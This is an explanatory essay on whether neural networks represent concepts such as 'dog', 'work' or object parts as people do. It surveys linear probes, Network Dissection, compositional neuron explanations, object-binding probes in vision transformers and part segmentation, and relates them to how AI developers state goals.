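# Do neural networks represent concepts at the level of detail people use to state goals?

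## What would it mean for a network to share a human concept?

Researchers who study concept representation in neural networks examine how trained networks group their inputs, and whether they group them as people do. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting the function's errors on examples. Nobody writes categories such as "dog" or "honest" into the network. It may learn to treat a group of inputs alike because doing so reduced its errors, and that group may or may not be the one people call dogs.

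The question matters in practice because developers now state what they want from AI systems in prose. In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is meant to govern its own models. The code's single overriding objective is that people must keep "meaningful control" over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft does not yet train on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. The draft forbids "mass harm" and deception, among other things (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise rules out using its models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms".

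Some clauses in such documents are easy to interpret, such as a requirement that a model halt when an authorised person shuts it down. Clauses that use words like "harm", "deception" or "meaningful" are much harder. A bluff in a card game and a surprise party both mislead someone, for example, but it is unclear whether either counts as deception. Misreadings matter more under the Microsoft draft. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the draft as requiring a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, so what the model does depends on which cases it counts as violations.

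Here, a concept is a way of sorting cases into those that fall under it and those that do not, possibly by degree. The line between them is the concept's boundary. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben adds that a learner who has a concept must also be able to do things with it, and can have it more or less well, as when a child adds positive numbers correctly but makes mistakes with negative ones. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. This standard is easy to meet, and "photograph with snow in it" meets it. A stated goal raises the narrower question of whether the network has the particular concept that the people who stated the goal meant by the word.

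### Representations, units and directions

When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ), often with thousands of entries. This list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. It defines a point in *n*-dimensional space, where inputs that the layer represents similarly lie close together.

A unit is a single neuron or channel, and in the simplest case its activity is one entry of the list. A direction is a set of weights *w* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ), and the sum *w*·*h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ measures how far a representation *h* lies along it. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. A concept could line up with one unit, spread over hundreds of units but still correspond to a single direction, or occupy a curved region of the space that no single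 direction captures.

### What a linear probe proves

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a labelled concept can be read from a representation. To build one for "animal", a researcher runs photographs with and without animals through the trained network and records its representation *h* of each. The researcher then fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for the animal photographs and negative for the rest, without changing the network. The probe is then tested on photographs not used for fitting. If it classifies 95% of them correctly where guessing would get 50%, the representation contains information about animals that a weighted sum can recover.

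The network may not use this information. Suppose a toy network decides whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene, and its last layer has two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The output depends only on *h*₁, but *h*₂ happens to be 1 when the photograph contains an animal and 0 otherwise. A probe with *w* = (0, 1) and *b* = −0.5 detects animals perfectly, yet if a researcher sets *h*₂ to zero for every photograph, the network's answers do not change. We should expect real networks to contain unused information like this, because it comes in with the input and training does not necessarily remove it.

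For this reason Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active on instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. A probe tests only the first condition. Testing with concept activation vectors, a technique by Been Kim and colleagues (2018), partly addresses the second. It fits a linear classifier as above, takes the direction at right angles to the dividing surface, and measures how the model's predictions change as the representation moves in that direction. In one image classifier, the prediction "apron" depended on a direction for women.

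Even a direction that changes the output may be mislabelled. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, a direction fitted for "basketball" may really be one for "orange". Only examples that have one property without the other, such as pumpkins or a blue basketball, can show which it is. A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading out what the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) checked for this by training probes to predict arbitrary labels given to words. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels is memorising, so its success on real ones is weak evidence about the network.

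A linear probe's failure to find a concept is also inconclusive. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, and the concept applies when they match. The two values completely determine whether the concept applies, but no weighted sum of them classifies all four combinations correctly. A linear probe's results would therefore suggest that the concept is missing or half-learned.

Comparing whole representations has a similar limit. A language model may place "man" relative to "king" much as it places "woman" relative to "queen", which suggests it has recovered some human-like structure. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which argues that people and AI systems must align their concepts before their values, accepts this but denies that such a match guarantees the model will use the concepts as people do.

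### How finely people sort

A terrier is also a dog and an animal. Psychologists call these the subordinate, basic and superordinate levels, after experiments by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976). Participants listed very few attributes shared by all furniture, many shared by chairs, and only a few more for kitchen chairs. The basic level was also the most general one at which members had similar outlines and people used similar movements to interact with them. People usually named pictures at this level too.

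Which level is basic depends partly on who is sorting. Rosch's team expected maple, trout and robin to be basic-level categories like "chair", but for their participants the basic level was tree, fish and bird. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor (1991) later showed that dog and bird experts, within their own field, recognise things at the subordinate level about as fast as at the basic one. People therefore sort at a range of levels, and a network could match them at one level but not at another. Stated goals tend to use words for general categories. If the members of such a category share few visible features, a learner that groups things by appearance has little basis for putting them together.

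People also consider some members of a category better examples than others. In another study, Rosch (1975) had people rate how good an example of its category each item was on a seven-point scale. For furniture, chairs and sofas were rated the best examples and telephones the worst. This difference is called typicality, and it also shows up in behaviour. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is one.

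A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is still a bird. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories: Well Defined or Fuzzy Sets?*, tested whether category membership has a sharp boundary by asking 30 people yes-or-no questions, such as whether a stroke is a disease. Sixteen said a stroke is a disease and 14 said it isn't. A month later, 11 of the 30 had changed their answer. People agreed with each other on clear cases and gave the same answers both times, but they reversed about 22% of their answers on items of intermediate typicality.

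### Kinds, parts and attributes

Terrier, dog and animal form a hierarchy of kinds. Every terrier is a dog, so whatever is true of all dogs is true of terriers. Handle and mug belong to a hierarchy of parts. A handle is not a kind of mug, so what is true of the mug (it holds coffee) need not be true of the handle. Attributes such as red or fragile belong to neither hierarchy, since they apply to members of many unrelated kinds.

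People move between these so easily that the difference rarely comes up, but examples alone do not always settle which one a word refers to. Rane and colleagues recall W. V. O. Quine's linguist, who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean rabbit or undetached rabbit part, and every act of pointing fits both. A network that learns from labelled photographs is in much the same position, because photographs labelled "dog" also show dog heads, fur and leads.

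The distinction between wholes and parts can determine whether an agent has broken a rule. Suppose an AI agent must never delete a user's files. If it opens a report and removes every paragraph, the file still exists, so the agent has followed the rule if it covers only whole files but broken it if it also covers their contents.

### Four ways to differ from a human concept

Suppose an agent has the rule "never delete the user's work" and is tidying a folder of 100 files, 20 of which the user would count as work. The agent deletes every file it doesn't count as work. Two standard measures, precision and recall, describe how well the agent's concept of work matches the user's. Precision is the share of the files the agent counts as work that the user would also count as work. Recall is the share of the user's 20 work files that the agent counts as work.

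The model's concept may be too fine, covering text documents but not the user's spreadsheets and drawings. It may be too coarse, covering everything the user ever saved, including old installers. It may be patchy, with roughly the right scope but missing scattered cases, such as work files of any type with "temp" in the name. Or it may cut across the human concept, grouping files by some other principle, such as whether anyone opened them in the past week.

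| Model's concept of "work" | Files it counts | Of these, real work | Precision | Recall | Work files deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fine | 8 | 8 | 100% | 40% | 12 |
| Too coarse | 50 | 20 | 40% | 100% | 0 |
| Patchy | 16 | 16 | 100% | 80% | 4 |
| Cutting across | 20 | 8 | 40% | 40% | 12 |

The coarse concept is the only one that deletes none of the user's work, though it leaves 30 files of clutter in place. Accuracy alone would not show this, because the coarse concept classifies 70 of the 100 files correctly, while the cross-cutting concept gets 76 and a model that counts nothing as work, and so deletes everything, gets 80.

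The instruction determines which error is harmful. If the user had written "wipe my work from this borrowed laptop and touch nothing else", a network using the coarse concept would delete 30 files the user meant to keep. With the fine concept, it would delete none of those but would leave 12 private files behind. To be safe, a prohibition needs a concept with high recall, while permission to do something drastic needs one with high precision.

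Patchy concepts are the hardest of the four to catch by spot checks. If an overseer asks the model about five of the 20 work files, chosen at random, the fine concept passes all five checks about 0.4% of the time and the patchy one about 28% of the time. Precision and recall alone cannot distinguish the two types, because a fine concept that covered 16 work files would score the same as the patchy one. To tell them apart, someone has to look at which files are missing. The gaps may also come from the measuring tool. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, can yield a patchy entry for a concept that the network itself handles well.

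A network's concept can include some things the human concept excludes and leave out others it includes, and the mismatch may go unnoticed until circumstances change. The standard example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained it on photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it shows that such a concept can pass for the right one, but not how often this happens when nobody arranges it. Rane and colleagues find the same pattern among people. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both speak of "motion", but the Aristotelian uses the term to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian uses it to explain the paths of projectiles, and neither concept is a narrower version of the other.

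### Whose boundary counts

The example assumed that 20 files count as work. One user might be able to identify those files, but a developer who writes a rule for millions of users has no such list. People also disagree about whether a stroke is a disease, and more persistently about what Rane and colleagues call complex concepts, such as love and democracy. In an experiment, "the human concept" is usually an average over the people who supplied the labels. A model that sided with the majority on the stroke question would still have contradicted 14 of the 30 participants.

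Suppose ten people sort the folder. All ten call the same 15 files work and the same 75 not work, but they split over the other ten, which include autosaved copies and a downloaded article with the user's highlights. A majority vote counts five of those ten as work, which gives the figure of 20. Measured against that, a model that counts only the unanimous 15 has a recall of 75%, and one that counts all 25 files with at least one vote has a precision of 80%. Neither model contradicts a label that all ten people agreed on. For a rule against deleting work, the model that protects 25 files is safer, but scoring by majority label gives it no credit for that. If the people who write the rule don't decide how to treat the ten disputed files, whoever labels the training examples will.

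## Do single units in vision networks match the objects, parts and attributes people label?

The simplest match between a network and a human concept would be a single unit that is active for every dog, for example, and for nothing else. Researchers had already found units roughly like this in image classifiers, including one for table lamps and one for bicycle wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured such matches by comparing every unit in a network with more than a thousand concepts that people had labelled in photographs. Many units matched a label, but usually only loosely, and much of the later work concerns how much such loose matches matter.

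### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit responds to the same small pattern at every position in the image. The unit's output is a coarse map of where it is active, which a researcher can lay over the outline of an object, such as a dog.

The team first assembled the outlines in a dataset called Broden, which merges five existing image collections and covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. A pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", but not "animal". The team also excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". Broden is therefore better suited to distinguishing wholes, parts and attributes than to comparing specific categories, such as "cat", with general ones, such as "animal".

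They then ran all of Broden's images through the network. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged the unit's activity maps to the size of the images and marked every region above the threshold. These regions form the unit's mask.

Last, they scored the mask against each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the area that mask and label share divided by the area that either covers:

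IoU = Σ|*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ|*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

Here *M*(*x*) is the unit's mask on image *x*, *L*(*x*) is the region labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. A perfect match scores 1. Each unit's label is the concept with the highest score, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. Suppose a unit's mask and the area labelled "dog" each cover 1,000 pixels, and 77 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 1,000 − 77 = 1,923 pixels, and 77/1,923 is just over 0.04, so the unit passes. But it misses 92% of the dog pixels, and 92% of the pixels it marks are something else. The overlap is still well above chance, because if each area covered 0.5% of all pixels, two unrelated areas would share only about 5 pixels.

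The same cut-off is strict for concepts that fill a lot of the image. The mask covers only 0.5% of positions, so if a colour covers 9% of all pixels, a unit whose entire mask fell on that colour would score 0.5/9, or about 0.06. Bau and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.04, but they report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged. The cut-off is adequate for comparing networks, but it gives much weaker grounds for calling a particular unit a dog detector.

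### What the units matched

The main test case was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, here trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. People looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and described the unit, which counted as interpretable if other people accepted the description. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by layer.

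| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Scene | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 91% | 71% |

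Nearly all of the interpretable units in the first layer match colours or textures, and more than half of those in the last layer match objects. A few units for materials make up the rest. Few units in any layer match parts, though a network could represent parts without having units dedicated to them.

The last two columns come from a vote in which raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those patches. In the fifth layer, they accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. The vote covered only the interpretable units, so 71% is about 138 of the layer's 256 units, or 54%. Raters accepted automatic labels less often for attributes than for objects. In that layer, they accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels, while they accepted 96% of the human descriptions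 of those texture units. For one unit in the fourth layer, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk".

The human vote that supports Network Dissection's score can't show whether a label is too broad, because raters saw only images that activated the unit strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit for pets and six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat, and a rater who sees only those three will accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Network Dissection's own score, IoU, separates the two, giving "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. The vote tests the unit's precision but not its recall. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms, because they treat the label as a guess about the unit.) They also took correct labels for real units,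 added as many wrong cases to each label as there were right ones, and checked whether various scores fell. IoU fell for 99.8% of units, and the score based on top images fell for none.

The concepts that units matched also depended on the network's training task. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Some units responded to groups of things that no everyday word covers. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets.

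### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues rotated the representation to test whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. Earlier researchers had reported that they were not, and with more than a thousand labels to choose from, perhaps any direction in the representation would match something.

Suppose one unit, *A*, is active on dogs and another, *B*, on cars. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (*A* + *B*)/√2 and (*B* − *A*)/√2. The first new unit is active on both dogs and cars, so neither label fits it well. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can recover *A* and *B* by rotating back. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations produced smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues also found a clear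 drop when they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects.

The labels therefore reflect something particular about the units that training produced. But a network can be just as accurate without this arrangement. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers on rotated and unrotated versions of the same representation, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated version and 51.9% with the unrotated one. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activity during training, also left far fewer detectors without hurting accuracy. A developer therefore can't assume that a network that performs well will represent concepts in single units.

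The test also compares units with random directions, which is a weak comparison because a random direction is unlikely to represent dogs. A linear probe, by contrast, searches for the best direction. A unit could easily beat 256 random mixtures and still detect dogs less well than a well-chosen combination of thirty units. The 80% drop shows that units are better than arbitrary directions, but not whether they are the best directions.

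### Whether a unit does the concept's work

Freiesleben requires that removing a unit also disrupt the concept's role in the network's predictions, which overlap cannot show. He finds the overlap itself unimpressive, since the best examples reach an IoU of about 30%. In ResNet, the type of network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit. The matches are also not one to one, since up to 37 ResNet units count as detectors for "airplane".

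Part of the low overlap comes from the fixed size of the mask. The finding that only a quarter of the concepts matched a unit is harder to explain away. The network may lack the other concepts, spread them over many units, or have no use for them in its task. The finding is therefore good evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but it does little to show whether the network has a given concept at all.

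To assess the concept's role, Freiesleben cites a follow-up study in which the same group removed units. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on individual classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at recognising airplanes, though he cites no experiment that tested this. The removals show that a single unit is rarely indispensable. They do not settle what a whole group contributes, because if all 37 units help ResNet recognise airplanes, removing a few should still change little.

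Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who changed how strongly training encouraged units to respond to particular classes. Performance could improve when training discouraged this selectivity, and it got worse when training encouraged it.

### When the label set lacks the right word

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. In the pet example, if "pet" were not on the list, "dog" would score highest, at 0.67, and the unit would seem to represent a narrower concept than it does.

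Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to get around this by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination would take too long, so they started with the best single labels, extended them one label at a time, and kept the ten best formulas at each length. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a small ResNet. Network Dissection had labelled one of these units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but this label was much too specific. A formula of ten labels raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, including pitches, tennis courts and baseball stadiums, but not football fields.

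Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with ten. Some rise was inevitable, because a longer formula can replace a shorter one only if it scores higher. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by eye and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words seemed to have nothing in common. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Another ten had concepts narrower than any label, such as water that is not blue.

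These formulas are approximate for two other reasons. They describe only a unit's highest activity, as *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out. The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives a way to compute the best formula and shows that 10–40% of the earlier formulas were suboptimal when labels overlapped.

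Another remedy is to drop the fixed list. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the human outlines with outlines from a model that can outline whatever a user names. At the highest activity levels, the explanations from the two sources shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others reflected gaps in the list: one unit seemed to detect shop windows, which the dataset did not label, and its score rose once the researchers added the term.

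Their most worrying case involves a network trained to tell bird species apart. When they tested it on photographs of everyday scenes, the top matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That is eight times Network Dissection's cut-off, even though the bird dataset contains no pool tables. Even a high overlap can result from testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on.

### Unit labels in vision transformers

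Many current vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer onwards. Network Dissection is hard to apply to these models. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating unit labels, notes that both Network Dissection and the logical formulas need outlined images and apply mainly to convolutional units.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied a substitute method, CLIP-Dissect, to four vision transformers. It labels each unit with whichever of 20,000 common English words best fits the images that activate the unit most, as judged by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The order in which concepts appeared across the layers resembled AlexNet's. In one model, 19 units in the first layer were labelled "green", while objects, plants and animals dominated the late layers.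 The order could have differed from AlexNet's, because a transformer's first layer can combine information from across the whole image.

The study doesn't show what share of units match a concept. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units that scored above their layer's average, so the number kept, 310 to 330 of the 768 in each layer, mostly reflects that cutoff. CLIP-Dissect also lacks two strengths of the original method. It scores whole images, so it can't directly distinguish a unit for dogs from one for dogs' heads. And it uses CLIP's scores instead of human labels to determine what counts as a dog, so it compares units with another network's concepts.

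Fine-grained labels are the least certain in any network. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how the possible error in a label's score depends on the test images. One common score is the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. By their formula, a concept present in one image in 1,000 needs about 250 times as many test images as a concept present in half of them to reach the same guaranteed accuracy. Because terriers appear in fewer images than animals in general, the label "terrier" needs far more test images than "animal".

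Human ratings suggest that single units are a poor way to interpret vision transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-specialists rated visualisations without knowing whether each showed a raw unit or a latent from a sparse autoencoder. Both groups found the raw units less interpretable in every layer. Middle layers were the hardest to interpret, partly because some latents there responded to things like vanishing points or the space between two objects. People can recognise these with effort but probably wouldn't include them in a list of labels.

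Researchers still label single units. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose descriptions and an image generator to produce pictures for testing them. They aim to avoid both fixed word lists and labels that are too specific, although Oikarinen and colleagues found that scoring labels on generated images favours labels that are too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reflects a split in current practice, labelling the units of convolutional ResNets directly but labelling sparse autoencoder latents for CLIP models.

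## Do vision models represent parts and wholes?

Few single units in AlexNet matched parts, but comparing whole representations may reveal parts that single units don't. A vision transformer represents each region of an image separately, so researchers can compare regions directly to test whether the network represents a mug's handle and body as belonging together, and whether it distinguishes between them.

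### The same-object probe

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each one separately, and every layer updates each patch's representation with information from the others. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used images of 518 by 518 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 1,369 patches per image. A mug might cover 40 of them. The design doesn't specify which patches belong to the same object, so if the network groups those 40, it has learned to do so. Psychologists call this grouping "binding".

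To test for binding, Li and colleagues trained a probe that takes the representations *x* and *y* of two patches and estimates the probability that both lie on the same object. The correct answers came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined the objects. A linear probe, which adds a score for *x* to a score for *y*, did relatively poorly, because a weighted sum cannot test whether two things match. The best probe was quadratic:

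P(same) = σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*)

Here *W* is a learned grid of weights on the products of entries in *x* and *y*, *b* is an offset, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

A probe could also do well by recognising kinds of things and linking any two patches of dog, even if they belong to different dogs. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another probe that assigned each patch to a class, such as "dog" or "chair", and then compared the classes. The quadratic probe did better, which suggests that the representations carry some information about individual objects as well as kinds.

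Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. With the large version of DINOv2, the quadratic probe reached 90.2%, about 64% fewer errors than always answering "different". DINOv2 learns without human labels, by training one copy of a network to match another copy's output on a different crop of the same photograph. A masked autoencoder (MAE) also learns without labels, by filling in hidden patches, but the probe reached only 76.3% on it. Learning without labels is therefore not enough to produce strong binding. Li and colleagues suggest that matching crops encourages a network to learn features that stay with an object across views.

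In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 72 students, showing them photographs with two dots and asking whether both dots were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. The team then trained a small classifier on each network's representations of the patches under the dots, using about 30,000 other pairs of dots, and tested it on the trials the students had seen.

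| Model | Training | Li and colleagues | Adeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Matching crops | – | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 | Matching crops | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Supervised | Human labels | 84.2% | 70.6–72.2% |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 82.9% | – |
| MAE | Filling in patches | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Always "different" | – | 72.6% | 50% |

The DINO models perform best in both studies, but MAE comes last in Li and colleagues' study and beats the supervised transformers in Adeli and colleagues'. This may be because Li and colleagues used each model's best layer, which for the supervised model was about 40% of the way through, while Adeli and colleagues used the last layer. A supervised model may bind objects midway and then lose some of that information. The evidence that DINOv2 does well is therefore stronger than the evidence that MAE does poorly.

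Li and colleagues also tested whether the same-object information affects performance. They estimated which component of each patch's representation carries this information, shuffled that component among the patches, and retrained a small network to outline individual objects. The mean IoU of its outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This partly meets Freiesleben's condition that removing a representation should disrupt what the model does with it. However, the shuffle may have disturbed other information too, because the method assumes that the probe cleanly separates same-object information from everything else.

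### How binding weakens with distance

Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe could score well just by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author study, measured how the probe's answer changes as two patches on the same object get further apart. The probability of "same" fell with distance and then levelled off, roughly following this formula:

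P(same | *d*) = *a*·exp(−*d*/λ) + *c*

Here *d* is the distance in patches, λ sets how slowly the probability falls, *c* is the level at which it settles, and *a* is how far above that level it starts. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of outlined photographs, the fit gave λ ≈ 5.5 and *c* ≈ 0.43. Singal does not report *a*, but the average probability for the nearest pairs was 0.69. If those pairs were about 1.5 patches apart, *a* is about 0.34. The formula then gives, at 3 and 15 patches:

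P(same | 3) ≈ 0.34 × 0.58 + 0.43 ≈ 0.63

P(same | 15) ≈ 0.34 × 0.07 + 0.43 ≈ 0.45

The second figure is close to the 0.44 that Singal measured for pairs more than 15 patches apart. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would typically link two patches of the same object only if they were less than about nine patches apart.

Large objects contain more pairs of distant patches, so the probe does worst on them. On ADE20K, its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches to 61.6% for those covering 64 or more. When Singal compared objects of similar size, accuracy still declined with distance, and at a given distance it was nearly the same for objects of different sizes. An object of 64 patches is not very large, since an 8-by-8 square would fill less than 5% of the grid that Li and colleagues used.

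The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, on both datasets, and in CLIP as well as the DINO models. Its size is less certain, because the fitted numbers depend on the probe as well as the network. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across probes. Singal takes the floor *c* as a sign that some binding survives at any distance, but a floor of 0.43 shows this only if distant patches on different objects score lower.

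Adeli and colleagues found that people took longer to answer correctly when two dots on the same object were further apart, and also when the dots fell on parts with different textures. So a network that binds distant patches less strongly may resemble people in this respect.

Continuous outlines contribute to binding in these networks, alongside cues such as nearness. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs, which it could not tell apart by colour or shape. Its accuracy generally fell when rotating or rearranging the patches broke up the blobs' outlines, but it stayed far above the 50.1% expected from guessing.

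Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 points less likely to identify two patches as lying on different objects when the objects were of the same class, such as two chairs. Matching the pairs for distance or size barely changed this gap. Some gap is expected because two chairs look alike, but a simple measure of the similarity between the patches' representations gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

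On ADE20K, the gap was largest about a quarter of the way through DINOv3 and halfway through DINOv2, and it had shrunk to between 4 and 6 points by the last layer. Li and colleagues saw the opposite trend in a test image they made with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the individual cars, while its later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. These results don't show where the confusion is worst, since Li and colleagues used one image and Singal tested only four layers of each model. Wherever it is worst, a system could detect the mugs on a table but fail to tell them apart, which would matter for a robot told to wash one mug and leave the one beside it.

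### Is a handle separate from its mug?

ADE20K also labels some parts of objects, so Singal paired a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch on the rest of the object. The probe linked the handle and mug as readily as it linked two patches within the mug, and far more readily than it linked patches from unrelated objects. Singal gives no figures for this comparison, but concludes that the representation groups a part with its whole and does not treat the part as a separate object.

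The first half of that conclusion follows, but the second does not, because the probe learned from outlines of whole objects. In its training data, a mug's handle and body counted as "same".

Suppose each patch's representation has two entries. The first is +1 for one mug and −1 for the mug next to it, and the second is +1 for a handle and −1 for a body. A probe trained to say whether two patches lie on the same mug learns to multiply their first entries and ignore the second ones. It then links a handle to its mug perfectly, even though the representation also separates handles from bodies perfectly. A probe trained to say whether two patches lie on the same *part* would use the second entry. Singal's result therefore shows that a network's grouping of a mug includes the handle, but not whether the network also represents the handle as a separate part.

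Work on finding parts suggests that vision models represent both parts and wholes. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, marked a region in one photograph and used DINOv3's representations to find the same thing in another, without further training. When they marked a person's head and looked for patches similar to its average representation, the matches could cover the whole person. They then compared each patch in the new photograph with every patch in the marked one and kept those whose closest match lay inside the marked head. This excludes a patch of chest, which is fairly similar to a head but more similar to another chest. The representations of the head and chest seem to share a strong signal of belonging to a person and differ in a weaker signal of which part they are.

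That would also explain why parts are harder to find than whole objects. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to features from different parts being very similar.

### How well parts can be recovered

Fairly simple tools work well for identifying whole categories in a vision model's representations. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to label patches of ADE20K photographs using the unchanged representations of *DINOv3*. It reached a mean IoU of 55.9%, compared with 63.0% for the best system on that dataset.

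The main test for parts is *PartImageNet* (2021), a dataset by Ju He, Shuo Yang and colleagues in which people outlined the parts of objects. In *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026), Yang, Neskovic and colleagues scored several models on both parts and whole objects, using a version of mean IoU that lets several predicted regions share one label. DINOv3 scored 56.4% on whole objects and 32.6% on parts, a gap of 23.8 points. The largest version of the team's own transformer, which passes information between patches through a small set of extra tokens, scored higher on both, at 75.4% and 48.8%, but its gap was 26.6 points.

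The gap probably overstates how much worse the networks represent parts. The objects and parts came from different datasets, and the same error lowers IoU more for small regions. If a predicted region is one patch too small on every side, an object 20 patches across scores 18²/20², or 81%, but a part 5 patches across scores 3²/5², or 36%. PartImageNet would allow a fairer comparison, because its part outlines can be merged into outlines of whole objects.

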